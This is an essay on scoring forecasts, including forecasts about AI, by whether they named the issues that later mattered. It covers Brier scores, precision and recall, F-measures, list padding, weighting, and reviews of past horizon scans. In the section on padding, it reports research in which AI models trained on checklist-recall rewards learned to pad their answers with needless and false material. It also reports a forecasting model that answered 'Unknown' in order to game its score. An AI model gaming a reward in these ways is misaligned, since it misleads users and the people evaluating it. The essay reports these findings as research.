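# Scoring AI forecasts on whether they picked the right variables

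## The difference between naming an issue and getting its number right

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened. Weather services and intelligence agencies do it, and more recently, so do people who study artificial intelligence. They usually grade a number. The forecaster states a probability, a date or a quantity, and once the outcome is known, a grader measures the gap between the two.

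Every such number follows an earlier decision about what was worth forecasting. Someone who publishes odds on next year's price of computer chips has decided that chip prices matter. That decision can be good or bad whether or not the odds turn out to be accurate, and graders have far fewer tools for judging the decision than for judging the odds.

### How graders score a number

To be scored, a forecast needs a probability and a resolution date, the day by which some agreed rule settles whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for statements such as "30% chance of rain". Meteorologists had by then been arguing about how to check forecasts for more than fifty years.

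The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the form now common for yes-or-no questions. The grader writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, takes the difference between that and the forecast probability, squares it, and averages the squares over all the questions. A forecaster who says 70% for an event that happens pays (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the cost is 0.7² = 0.49. Zero is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors on both outcomes, so on his scale the same 70% costs 0.18. Some papers still use it.)

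Because the penalty is squared, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while rounding up to 100% to sound sure gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Counting how often a forecaster lands on the correct side of 50% lacks this property, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) advises against using that count as more than a sanity check.

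*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a recent paper by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, rescales the Brier score by subtracting its square root from one, so 0.09 becomes 70%. This doesn't change the ranking of forecasters.

Graders also check calibration. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, explains that when a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) imagines someone who only ever says 60% or 40%, and whose events happen at exactly those rates. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. The Brier score reveals the problem, because they average 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes a similar point about unlikely events, where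 quoting the historical average can give better calibration than trying to predict. It recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and a logarithmic score together.

### What the score leaves out

All of these methods work on questions that somebody has already asked. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments that made Tetlock's methods famous, in which forecasters answered more than 400 questions over four years. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers wanted questions whose answers their question writers considered between 10% and 90% likely, because a question that everybody gets right, or whose forecast nobody can improve, does not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

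That is a sound way to compare people, but it didn't ensure that the questions covered what mattered. A participant who noticed that a decisive factor was missing from the list could not earn points for noticing it. Tetlock conceded this in his 2015 class, where he compared tournaments to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He said researchers knew a good deal about measuring accuracy and much less about measuring the quality of questions.

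Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, wrote in its 2026 post *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that no benchmark measures the work of deciding what to ask. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the description fits ForecastBench, a public ranking of human and AI forecasters that scores answers to questions built from data series or taken from forecasting platforms. The choice of questions also reflects the question writer's view of the world. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of one survey on AI progress in 2025 concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, reflecting a particular theory of where AI was heading.

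A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, uses a related distinction from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. A forecast's quality is how well it matches events, and its value is how much it helps someone make a decision. Brier reported in 1950 that one of the main objections to scoring forecasts was that the best-scoring ones might not be the most useful.

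### Issue identification

Issue identification means naming in advance the factors that turn out to matter, whether or not the forecast gets their numbers right. An issue, or variable, is any factor that a forecaster names as important. In forecasts about AI, it may be a bottleneck, which is an input or condition whose shortage limits the pace of progress, such as chips or electricity. It may also be a capability, something that AI systems become able to do, such as writing working software, or a risk, such as criminals using AI models for fraud.

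Capabilities are the easiest to check afterwards because they either arrived or didn't. To check a bottleneck, a grader has to judge whether more of the scarce input would have sped things up. Risks are awkward because people who heed a warning may prevent the event that would have proved it right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that it would be poor form to celebrate having foreseen a train wreck that somebody could have averted. A grader who settles these matters can then compute what share of the named issues mattered (precision) and what share of the issues that mattered were named (recall).

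A forecaster can name the right issue and still score worse than one who missed it, as an invented example shows. Anna answers forty questions about the next five years of AI, on benchmark scores, subscription prices and numbers of published papers, but none on electricity. Her 70% forecasts come true seven times in ten, and her average Brier score is an excellent 0.10. Ben makes a single forecast, giving an 80% chance that a shortage of connections to the electricity grid will be what holds AI back within two years. The shortage does become the constraint, but in year five. Ben's Brier score is therefore 0.8² = 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 he would have received for a forecast of 50%.

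| | Number right | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Issue named** | The decisive factor, with a sound probability or date | Ben: the decisive factor, with a date three years too early |
| **Issue not named** | Anna: sound probabilities about other things | Poor probabilities about other things |

A grid operator would have learned nothing useful from Anna's forecast alone. Ben's would have led the operator to order transformers too early, which costs money. But if transformers take four years to arrive, Ben's warning came at about the right time for the people who had to act on it. The harm done by a wrong date depends on how long preparation takes, which the Brier score doesn't take into account.

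Karger and colleagues recognise both mixed cells in the table. They write that a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory, or "wrong yet right on fundamental drivers". To address this, they propose that skilled forecasters judge one another's questions and explanations.

Some organisations set out to do what Ben did. A horizon scan is an organised search, usually by a panel of experts, for early signs of little-known threats and opportunities, and it tends to produce a short list. Its organisers want to widen the range of futures under discussion rather than predict which will happen, so they attach few numbers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, for example, mostly gives only a rough time frame and a priority for further research. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 health technology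 scans from their own institute and found no assessment of certainty in any of them.

### The argument over numbers

The argument for grading forecasts on their choice of issues is that a government can stock vaccines or build power lines only for contingencies that someone has identified. Accurate answers to the wrong questions do not identify any more of them. Karger and colleagues, writing about threats to human survival, accept that tracking the odds of near-term events helps only if those events are precursors of the disaster in question. Precise questions also tend to be small. Tetlock's own examples are Spanish bond yields, which are weak evidence of whether the eurozone will hold together, and a naval clash in the South China Sea, which is weak evidence of what China's leaders intend.

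Nassim Taleb, known for his writing on rare and extreme events, has made the point much more forcefully, and he and his co-authors called the tournament work a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues fairly restate the objection as being that a 10% gain in accuracy on next year's global temperature is worth nothing if the same forecasters miss a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a sudden 3°C jump. They answer that nobody would reject a method for improving human eyesight by 30% just because people still could not see predators miles away.

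The case for putting numbers on forecasts is older than the tournaments and grew out of bad experience with words. In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled his questioner, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the issue and the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the probability. No attack came, but the phrase was too vague for anyone to tell whether the estimate had been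 wrong.

Tetlock (2014) argues in *Forecasting Tournaments* that ordinary debate makes it easy to excuse failed forecasts, and that tournaments remove those excuses by requiring claims that anyone can check. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) recommend numerical probabilities to address the same problem, which they call vague verbiage. Giving credit for merely naming issues could bring the excuses back, since a pundit who names forty dangers will see a few of them come true.

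Long lists are also bad for the people who use them. Kent wanted to keep the word "possible", with no odds attached, for important things whose likelihood nobody could estimate, so that readers would make contingency plans. But he warned that a reader who meets too many trivial "possibles" stops paying attention to any of them. Tetlock and colleagues used curves to illustrate the trade-off between catching events and raising false alarms, assuming roughly the skill of superforecasters, the tournaments' top performers. To catch half of the events that will happen, such forecasters must accept false alarms on 16% of those that will not. Catching 84% means false alarms on half, and catching 99% means false alarms on 90%. The curves are hypothetical and come from questions of middling likelihood, so they probably overstate how well anyone could forecast rare disasters.

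Covid-19 suggests that naming an issue is not enough. Microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier, yet officials ignored the signals that multiplied in the autumn of 2019. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10% that autumn. They argue that preparing for everything is unaffordable, so priorities have to rest on probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. That seems right, but someone still has to name a threat before anyone can estimate its probability.

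### A record with four columns

It is better to record naming an issue and getting its number right separately, because a single mark cannot show both. For each item in a forecast, a grader can record whether the forecaster named the issue, got the direction of change right, identified the mechanism (how the factor came to matter), and got the number or date right. This four-column record is a home-made method, not an established scoring rule, and it deliberately gives no total.

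The annual State of AI Report supplies real cases to try it on. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, which the next edition grades. By the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. Here are three of those misses in four columns.

| Prediction | Issue named | Direction | Mechanism | Number or date |
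|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Yes | Right | Mostly right; it came through export controls | Wrong, by about three years |
| 2023: some group spends over $1 billion training a single model | Yes | Right | Not stated | Wrong; it took more than a year |
| Investment in humanoid robots trails off because the robots find no market | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

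All three forecasts got the same grade under a one-year time limit. But someone who took the first one seriously in 2018 would have been watching the right industry when chips became the centre of American export controls in 2022, while someone who took the third seriously would have bet against a boom. The paper defends its strictness about early calls on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." That is right for the fourth column, where the chip prediction fails, but the failure is no reason to erase its credit in the first column.

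The danger in the first column is giving credit too easily. Someone who wrote in 2018 that "geopolitics will affect AI" could claim a yes there too. A strict grader would ask whether the sentence told readers what to watch, and would enter "not stated" in the remaining columns instead of guessing, four years later, what the forecaster meant.

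## Rules for scoring which issues a forecast named

The four-column record covers one item at a time. To compare whole forecasts, a grader also needs a rule for scoring lists, which may differ greatly in length. People who build search engines faced a similar problem decades ago, because a search returns some irrelevant documents and misses some relevant ones. The measures they settled on also work for lists of issues.

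### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Suppose that five years after two forecasts, a panel decides that ten issues mattered. Forecaster A named six issues, including four of the ten. Forecaster B named forty, including nine of the ten.

A's precision is 4/6, or 0.67, and B's is 9/40, or 0.23. With ten issues to find, A's recall is 0.40 and B's is 0.90. (Health researchers, who have checked early-warning lists of new medical technologies this way, call the two measures positive predictive value and sensitivity.) The F-measure combines them:

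F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Here P is precision, R is recall, and β is a number the grader chooses. The formula comes from a 1979 textbook by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) explains β as how many times more important recall is than precision. At β = 1, the formula gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall can't make up for very low precision.

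| | Named | Hits | Precision | Recall | F with β = 1 | F with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.43 |
| B | 40 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.36 | **0.56** |

A wins with β = 1 and B wins with β = 2. The reason is easier to see with the formula in counts, which *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) gives as (1 + β²) × hits / (β² × issues that mattered + issues named). For A at β = 2, that is 5 × 4 / (4 × 10 + 6), or 0.43. Each miss counts β² times as much as each false alarm, so at β = 2 one miss is as bad as four false alarms. A and B tie when a miss is about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

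No statistical argument can settle that ratio. A health ministry that can look into a false alarm with a short memo, but might lose thousands of lives to a miss, should prefer B. A foundation with money for three projects should probably prefer A. Whoever will use the list should choose β, before seeing which forecast scores higher.

Precision and recall can differ widely in a real forecasting programme. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated system that e-mailed about forty warnings a day to IARPA, most notably of protests in ten Latin American countries. In one month its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.82. In Brazil it predicted every protest on the official list, but fewer than half of its warnings matched a protest. In Colombia 94% of its warnings matched a protest, but it missed 41% of the protests. Ramakrishnan and colleagues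 expected different analysts to want different balances between precision and recall.

Powers (2015) argues in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that the F-measure is unsuitable for most of its uses, partly because it ignores true negatives, the items that a system correctly left out. This is hardly a drawback for lists of issues, since nobody can count all the issues a forecaster was right not to mention. The stronger complaint is that a single number doesn't show the balance between precision and recall, so a grader should publish both next to it.

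### Padding the list

Forecasters who know the scoring rule will adapt to it. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that, with β = 1, naming another issue raises the expected score if its chance of mattering is at least half the best F-measure the forecaster can reach. For a forecaster at 0.50, like A, that threshold is 25%. A higher β lowers it. According to *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019), the threshold can never exceed 1/(1 + β²), which is 50% for β = 1 and 20% for β = 2. With β = 2 and B's score of 0.56, the threshold is 11%.

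Lipton and colleagues also proved that a forecaster with no idea which issues will matter does best by naming all of them. If ten of 200 candidate issues will matter, picking ten at random earns an average F-measure of 0.05, while naming all 200 earns about 0.10. With β = 2, the scores are 0.05 and 0.21. These scores are all low, but padding the list still doubles or quadruples them without adding any knowledge.

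Scoring gets much worse when it ignores precision altogether, as public debate tends to do. After a crash or a flood, journalists look for the people who predicted it and seldom ask what else those people predicted. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that when forecasters are judged this way, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." They simulated 10,000 cases with a well-informed forecaster and an "extremist" who always guessed 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the well-informed forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

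Recall has this weakness because the grader starts with what happened and then looks for a forecast that mentioned it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted and then checking how they turned out, which for a list of issues means measuring precision.

To train a model on open-ended questions, AI developers often write a checklist of what a good answer should contain and reward the model for the share it covers, which is recall. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training a small model this way on medical questions. Its answers covered more of the checklist, but they became longer and included more needless and false material. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's answers in only 10.6% of comparisons, against 68.0% when the reward was an F-measure. Across the paper's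 tests, the F-measure reward cut length by a factor of up to 2.6 for similar coverage.

Graders tend to reward recall because it is easier to list what a forecast should name than what it shouldn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in one set of checklists went to criteria that reward the presence of something, and explains that the ways an answer can go wrong are much harder to list. Similarly, a panel looking back at a decade of AI can list ten things that mattered but won't list the thousands that didn't.

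The simplest way to stop padding is to cap the number of issues each forecaster can name, say at ten. But a cap forces someone who sees twelve real dangers to drop two, and it tempts people to combine several issues under one broad heading.

A points budget is more flexible. Each forecaster spreads 100 points over as many issues as they like and scores the points placed on issues that mattered. This discourages padding, because every point placed on a long shot is one fewer for a likelier issue. But forecasters would then name only their safest issue. If one issue has an 80% chance of mattering and another has a 40% chance, putting everything on the first earns 80 points on average, while an even split earns 60. Counting the square root of the points placed on each issue that mattered fixes this, and the best division becomes 80 points on the first issue and 20 on the second. However, most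 participants would find this rule hard to understand at first.

Neither remedy stops a forecaster from naming one issue in five ways. Ryu and colleagues handle the same problem in their model's answers by giving each checklist item one unit of credit and dividing it among all the sentences that address it. A grader of forecasts can divide the credit for each issue in the same way.

### Weighting some hits more than others

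So far each issue has counted the same, though some matter more than others. If two of the ten issues transformed the industry and the other eight were only notable, a grader might give the two big ones five points each and the others one point each, for a total of 18. Suppose A's four hits include both big issues, while B's nine include only one. A's weighted recall is then 12/18, or 0.67, and B's is 13/18, or 0.72. Weighting nearly closes the large gap in recall between them, and A now has the higher F-score even with β = 2, at 0.67 to B's 0.50.

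Search researchers have long used a coarse version. In the method that *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes, assessors split a good answer into small facts and mark each one "vital" or merely "okay". *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) mentions a finer scale on which a fact's weight depends on how many assessors think it important. A vote of this kind is harder for one panel member to bend, although assessors who read the same newspapers will tend to overrate the same things. (A grader could also weight issues by value of information, meaning how much an answer would shift one's view of a larger question.)

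If importance weights give fifty points for a hit on a world-changing issue, but the penalty for a false alarm is the same whatever the issue's size, forecasters will fill their lists with wars and collapses. To prevent this, the grader can ask forecasters to state each issue's importance in advance and deduct points in proportion if the issue turns out not to matter. But this also penalizes people who correctly warn about grave dangers with a 5% chance of happening. For such dangers, it is better to let the forecaster attach a probability and grade it separately.

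A second weight reflects how surprising the named issue is. A forecast written in 2026 that says chip supply will matter for AI would be correct but unhelpful, because anyone could write it. EMBERS shows how much credit repetition can earn. One of its five component models reissued combinations of place, cause and type of protester that had recurred over the previous three months. It averaged 3.0 out of 4 on the programme's quality score, against 3.11 for the whole system. The full system beat a similar base-rate method by nearly half a point in months of unusual upheaval, such as June 2013, when a rise in bus fares set off mass protests in Brazil. In ordinary months their scores differed little.

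To reward surprise, a grader can give each hit minus the logarithm of the share of contemporaries who named the same issue. With logarithms to base two, an issue that half of them named is worth 1 point, one that 90% named is worth 0.15, and one that 1% named is worth 6.6. (One rubric for AI scenarios, which multiplies correctness by difficulty, uses a judge's opinion in place of the head count.)

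This gives almost no credit for repeating the consensus, but it also encourages forecasters to name unlikely issues. A consensus issue with a 90% chance of mattering earns 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.14 points on average. An issue that only 1% of people named, with a 5% chance of mattering, earns 0.05 × 6.6, or 0.33. Subtracting one point for each named issue that turns out not to matter reverses the order, so the rare issue loses 0.62 points on average and the consensus issue gains 0.04. An issue that rare is then worth naming only if the forecaster thinks it has at least about a 13% chance of mattering, which seems a reasonable bar.

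Scoring an issue by how few people named it causes several problems. The grader needs a record of what contemporaries were saying before the forecast came out, because a forecast that persuaded others to name the same issue would otherwise lower its own score. An issue that nobody else named would get an infinite score, so the forecaster has to be counted as part of the crowd. The maximum score then depends on the size of the crowd, and is 4.3 points among twenty people but 10 among a thousand. Some people also leave out an issue because they think it is too obvious to mention.

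### Early warnings and vague ones

*EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) separates two measures of time that people often merge. Lead time is the number of days between the warning and the first news report, and date quality is the gap between the predicted date and the actual one. Ben, who foresaw the shortage of grid connections but dated it three years too early, has an excellent lead time and poor date quality. Date quality belongs in the fourth column, but lead time should be scored with the naming of the issue because it determines whether anyone could have used the warning.

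Rewarding lead time without limit would favour people who name everything early and never withdraw anything. It can also reward people for reporting events that are already scheduled. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the quality of warnings fell as lead time grew but rose again at the longest lead times, because organisers had announced some protests on Facebook well in advance. A sensible rule gives full credit to a warning that comes early enough for its users to prepare, and no extra credit for coming earlier. It should also make each warning expire. EMBERS counted a match only if the predicted and actual dates fell within seven days of each other. AI forecasts would need windows of years, and any window will deny credit to somebody who was right but very early.

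A grader can count back from the date a newspaper gives for a protest, but an electricity shortage has no definite start date. The grader has to define one, for instance as the first quarter in which three large AI companies report delays for lack of power, and should write down that definition before looking at any forecast.

The rule on how broad an issue may be matters at least as much as the rule on timing. "Safety" covers fraud, bioweapons, faulty medical advice and much more, so a forecast that names it is far less likely to miss than one that names "US export controls on chips". If both count as one hit, the scoring rewards vague forecasts.

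EMBERS scored a warning's location on three levels, giving a third of the marks each for the correct country, state and city. A level counted only if the broader levels were also correct. The same method would work for AI, with "supply of computing power" as the broadest level, "access to advanced chips" as the next and "US export controls" as the most specific. A forecaster who got only the broadest level right for all ten issues would then have a recall of 0.33, less than the 0.40 that A earned with four exact matches.

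Strict matching also helps to show which forecasters have skill, because lenient matching understates the gap between stronger and weaker ones. Under a lenient rule, the EMBERS system beat the base-rate method by about 0.4 points on its four-point scale. When a match also required the predicted place to be within 300 kilometres of the real one, the lead grew to about 1.0.

One broad item can still cover several issues. The programme prevented this by pairing warnings with events one to one, so that each warning could count for at most one protest. Applied to AI, this rule would let "safety" match only one entry on the panel's list. However, somebody has to draw up the ladder beforehand, and a truly new issue won't be on it. For such an issue, the forecaster can be asked to write down what would show that it had *not* mattered. If the forecaster can't do so, the item is too broad to score.

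### Who decides what mattered

Every measure above depends on the reference list, which in the example is the ten issues. EMBERS had an unusually good list because analysts at MITRE, an independent organisation, compiled it from newspaper reports of protests, and the team that built the system took no part. But the list left out protests that no newspaper covered, so the scoring did not count them.

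If the entrants' own forecasts help determine the list of issues, the scoring can penalise originality. Powers recalls that in the early years of TREC, a series of contests for search systems, the organisers collected the documents that the first systems had found and had people judge only those. Later, better systems found relevant documents that the earlier ones had not returned, and the graders marked those documents wrong. A panel that judges AI forecasts by what the well-known forecasts discussed would make the same mistake and penalise forecasters who noticed something the others missed.

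The length of the panel's list also affects the result. Suppose a more generous panel decides that twenty issues mattered, including all six of A's and fifteen of B's. With β = 1, B now leads by 0.50 to 0.46, even though the forecasts and β are the same as before.

Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. A panel member who has just lived through a chip shortage will read "hardware may be a constraint" as a prediction of the shortage. Forecasters who sit on the panel, or write the retrospectives it relies on, can raise the ranking of the issues they named without being dishonest.

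The best protection is to write the criteria before the period begins. For example, an issue might count as having mattered if it delayed or sped up at least two major AI projects by six months, or if it led to a national law. The panel should draw up its list from many kinds of source without seeing the forecasts, and a second panel should repeat the work to show how far the two agree. If nobody can say how many issues mattered in total, the grader should drop recall and report only how many of the named issues mattered. This process is slow and costs money, and criteria written in advance will miss kinds of importance that nobody anticipated.

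### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Asking for probabilities and using a proper score, such as Brier's, would avoid many of these judgements. But a proper score rewards honest probabilities for a set of outcomes fixed in advance. Lerch and colleagues' formal definition starts from that set and does not cover a forecaster who adds an outcome to it.

Open-ended questions can still give forecasters little reason to name an unlikely answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on questions without options, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². The rule is proper, and an honest forecaster's expected score is q². That is 0.36 for an answer given a 60% chance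 but only 0.01 for one given a 10% chance, barely more than the zero for not answering.

When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on that score alone, it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. They then added a full point for a correct answer, whatever the stated probability q, and the share fell to about 4%. Accuracy rose and the Brier score was no worse. The extra point does not depend on q, so stating q honestly still maximizes the expected score, which is now 0.11 for a 10% hunch. This is good evidence for rewarding the name and the probability separately, but it worked because the model could give only one answer per question. If a forecast could list any number of answers, the same bonus would again reward padding the list.

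In those questions, someone else had already noticed that Ukraine was about to get a new prime minister. The harder case is a possibility the forecaster has never considered. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness, and it differs from giving something a low probability. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Hydropower was a good choice for the climate, but coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision.

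Awareness can grow by refinement or expansion. In refinement, a person splits an existing possibility, as when "chips" becomes "export controls" and "factory capacity". In expansion, the person adds a possibility inconsistent with everything already on the list. A grader who finds no mention of electricity in an old forecast can't tell whether the forecaster had dismissed it or never thought of it. Asking forecasters to publish the issues they considered and rejected would settle that with little effort.

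Ordinary probability theory explains how to revise beliefs when one of the listed possibilities turns out to be true, but it has no rule for adding a possibility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed one. When a new possibility appears, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old, mutually exclusive ones should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P₊(A) / P₊(B)

P is the person's probability before the discovery and P₊ the probability after it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the main bottleneck for AI will be ideas (50%), data (30%) or chips (20%). A colleague mentions electricity, and the forecaster gives it 20%. The other three probabilities fall to 40%, 24% and 16%, still in the ratio 5:3:2.

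Based on the rule, one way to compare forecasters with different lists is to remove the items that only one of them named, rescale the rest to 100%, and score those. This is fair on the shared items, but it removes all credit for thinking of electricity, which is what the score should have rewarded.

The rule doesn't always hold, either. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter a close friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late. An affair seems far more likely than mere friendship until another friend mentions the possibility of a surprise birthday party. This new possibility reasonably changes the ratio between the two old ones. Adding electricity to the bottleneck forecast could also change the old ratios, since a power shortage is a sign that companies have found plenty of chips to plug in. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds that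 beliefs measured after a discovery may also reflect ordinary learning. So a grader shouldn't mark a forecaster down just because the old ratios changed.

An older idea is to include a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and take the probability of any new discovery from its share. If the forecaster had reserved 20% for "something else", electricity could take that 20% and the other figures would not change. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a full catch-all makes sense, because nobody can grasp the set of *all* other ways the world might be. They accept a more modest, "subjective" catch-all that covers whatever the person suspects they have left out. *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, by de Canson, defends catch-alls and argues that they allow standard probability theory to handle growing awareness well. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) also treats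 discovery as something people can have beliefs about in advance.

To be scored, a forecast only needs a list of candidates and a probability that the answer is not on it. For example, a forecaster can publish six candidate bottlenecks with a 30% chance that the main one in 2031 will be none of them. In 2031 a panel names the main bottleneck, and the grader checks whether it was among the six. The grader then gives the 30% forecast a Brier score, and can check calibration over many such lists.

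Scoring the probability a forecaster puts on "something else" measures how well they know the limits of their own list. That probability gets no credit in the first column, because nobody can act on "something else", for example by ordering transformers. A forecaster could also get a nearly perfect score by listing six absurd bottlenecks and putting 99% on the catch-all. To prevent that, the grader should pool the issues from all the forecasters into one list and ask each forecaster how likely it is that the answer lies outside it.

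## Reviews of past horizon scans and technology lists

Hardly anyone goes back to check old lists of coming issues. For *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues collected 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010 and found 685 health technologies in them, from smart pill bottles to an HIV vaccine. The median forecast was for ten years ahead, so the dates for many had already passed. They sorted the technologies by type and purpose but left it to later research to find out how many had arrived.

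A few groups in medicine, conservation and technology forecasting have checked how many of the issues named in past lists turned out to matter. The share ranged from 14% to 73%, depending on the list and, in large part, on what the graders counted as mattering.

### A warning centre graded like a medical test

In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) compared predictions of impact by the National Horizon Scanning Centre, Britain's main early-warning system for new health technologies, with experts' opinions of the technologies' impact three to five years later. They adapted the method doctors use to evaluate a test for a disease, which compares the test's results with a more reliable diagnosis.

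The centre's recall was 71% and its precision 14%. It correctly set aside 73% of the technologies that turned out to have little impact (its specificity), and 98% of all the technologies it set aside turned out to have little impact (its negative predictive value). The counts below are reconstructed from the published rates and reproduce all four percentages.

| | Large impact later | Little impact later | Total |
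|---|---|---|---|
| **Centre predicted a large impact** | 5 hits | 30 false alarms | 35 |
| **Centre did not** | 2 misses | 82 correct rejections | 84 |
| **Total** | 7 | 112 | 119 |

The centre flagged 35 technologies and found five of the seven important ones, a precision of 14%. Picking 35 at random would have found about two. Precision was low because only seven of the 119 technologies were important. The centre wrongly flagged 30 of the 112 unimportant ones (27%), which is six times its number of hits. If half of all the technologies had been important, the same error rates would have given a precision of 73%. With only seven important, the centre could have reached 50% only by cutting its false alarms from 30 to five without losing a hit.

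The 98% also looks more impressive than it is because important technologies are rare. A centre that dismissed every technology would have given no warnings, yet 94% of its calls would have been correct, compared with 73% for the real centre. Anyone scoring forecasts of rare, important issues should therefore ignore the overall share of correct calls.

Simpson and colleagues judged the centre's accuracy acceptable. That seems fair for a first filter, since officials had to read 35 briefings instead of 119 to learn about five of the seven technologies that mattered. But with only seven important cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 71% recall runs from 36% to 92%, so the centre may normally catch little more than a third of important technologies, or nearly all of them. One extra hit or miss would move recall by 14 percentage points. A review of AI forecasts that identifies ten issues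 that mattered will be nearly as uncertain.

### How conservation scientists choose fifteen issues

The best-known series of horizon scans comes from conservation. Since 2009, a panel led by William Sutherland of Cambridge University has published an annual list of about fifteen little-known developments that could affect wildlife. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, call the method Delphi-style, after a type of survey in which experts score items anonymously, discuss them and score them again.

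Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the latest round in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted an estimated 700 people between them, then each submitted two to five issues. The organisers reduced the 96 submissions to 88 by merging duplicates and removing some that were out of scope. Every participant then privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact over the next five to ten years. Because people tire as they work down a long list, the organisers sent out three versions in different orders.

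The organisers turned the scores into ranks and took 35 issues to a workshop in September 2025. Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five issues submitted by others. Wintle and colleagues explain that organisers usually assign issues to people who are not experts on them, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. After the discussion, everyone scored the issues again, and the 15 with the highest median ranks made the list.

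Anyone who later grades the scan has to allow for two of the panel's rules. First, the panel normally drops an issue if more than 55% of participants have already heard of it. It leaves out habitat loss because everyone knows about it, so counting habitat loss as a miss would be unfair. Second, the panel limits the scan's scope. In the 2026 round, the organisers excluded six submissions about shifts in government funding as out of scope, even though their introduction mentions record global cuts in funding for science and conservation. If those cuts shape the next decade of conservation more than any item on the list, the scan will have missed them even though participants had raised them.

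### The 2009 list ten years later

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, revisited the 15 issues from the first scan. They traced each one through the scientific literature and the news media, and looked at how aware 12 conservation organisations had become of the issues and how involved in them. Five issues appeared to have had widespread prominence and effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

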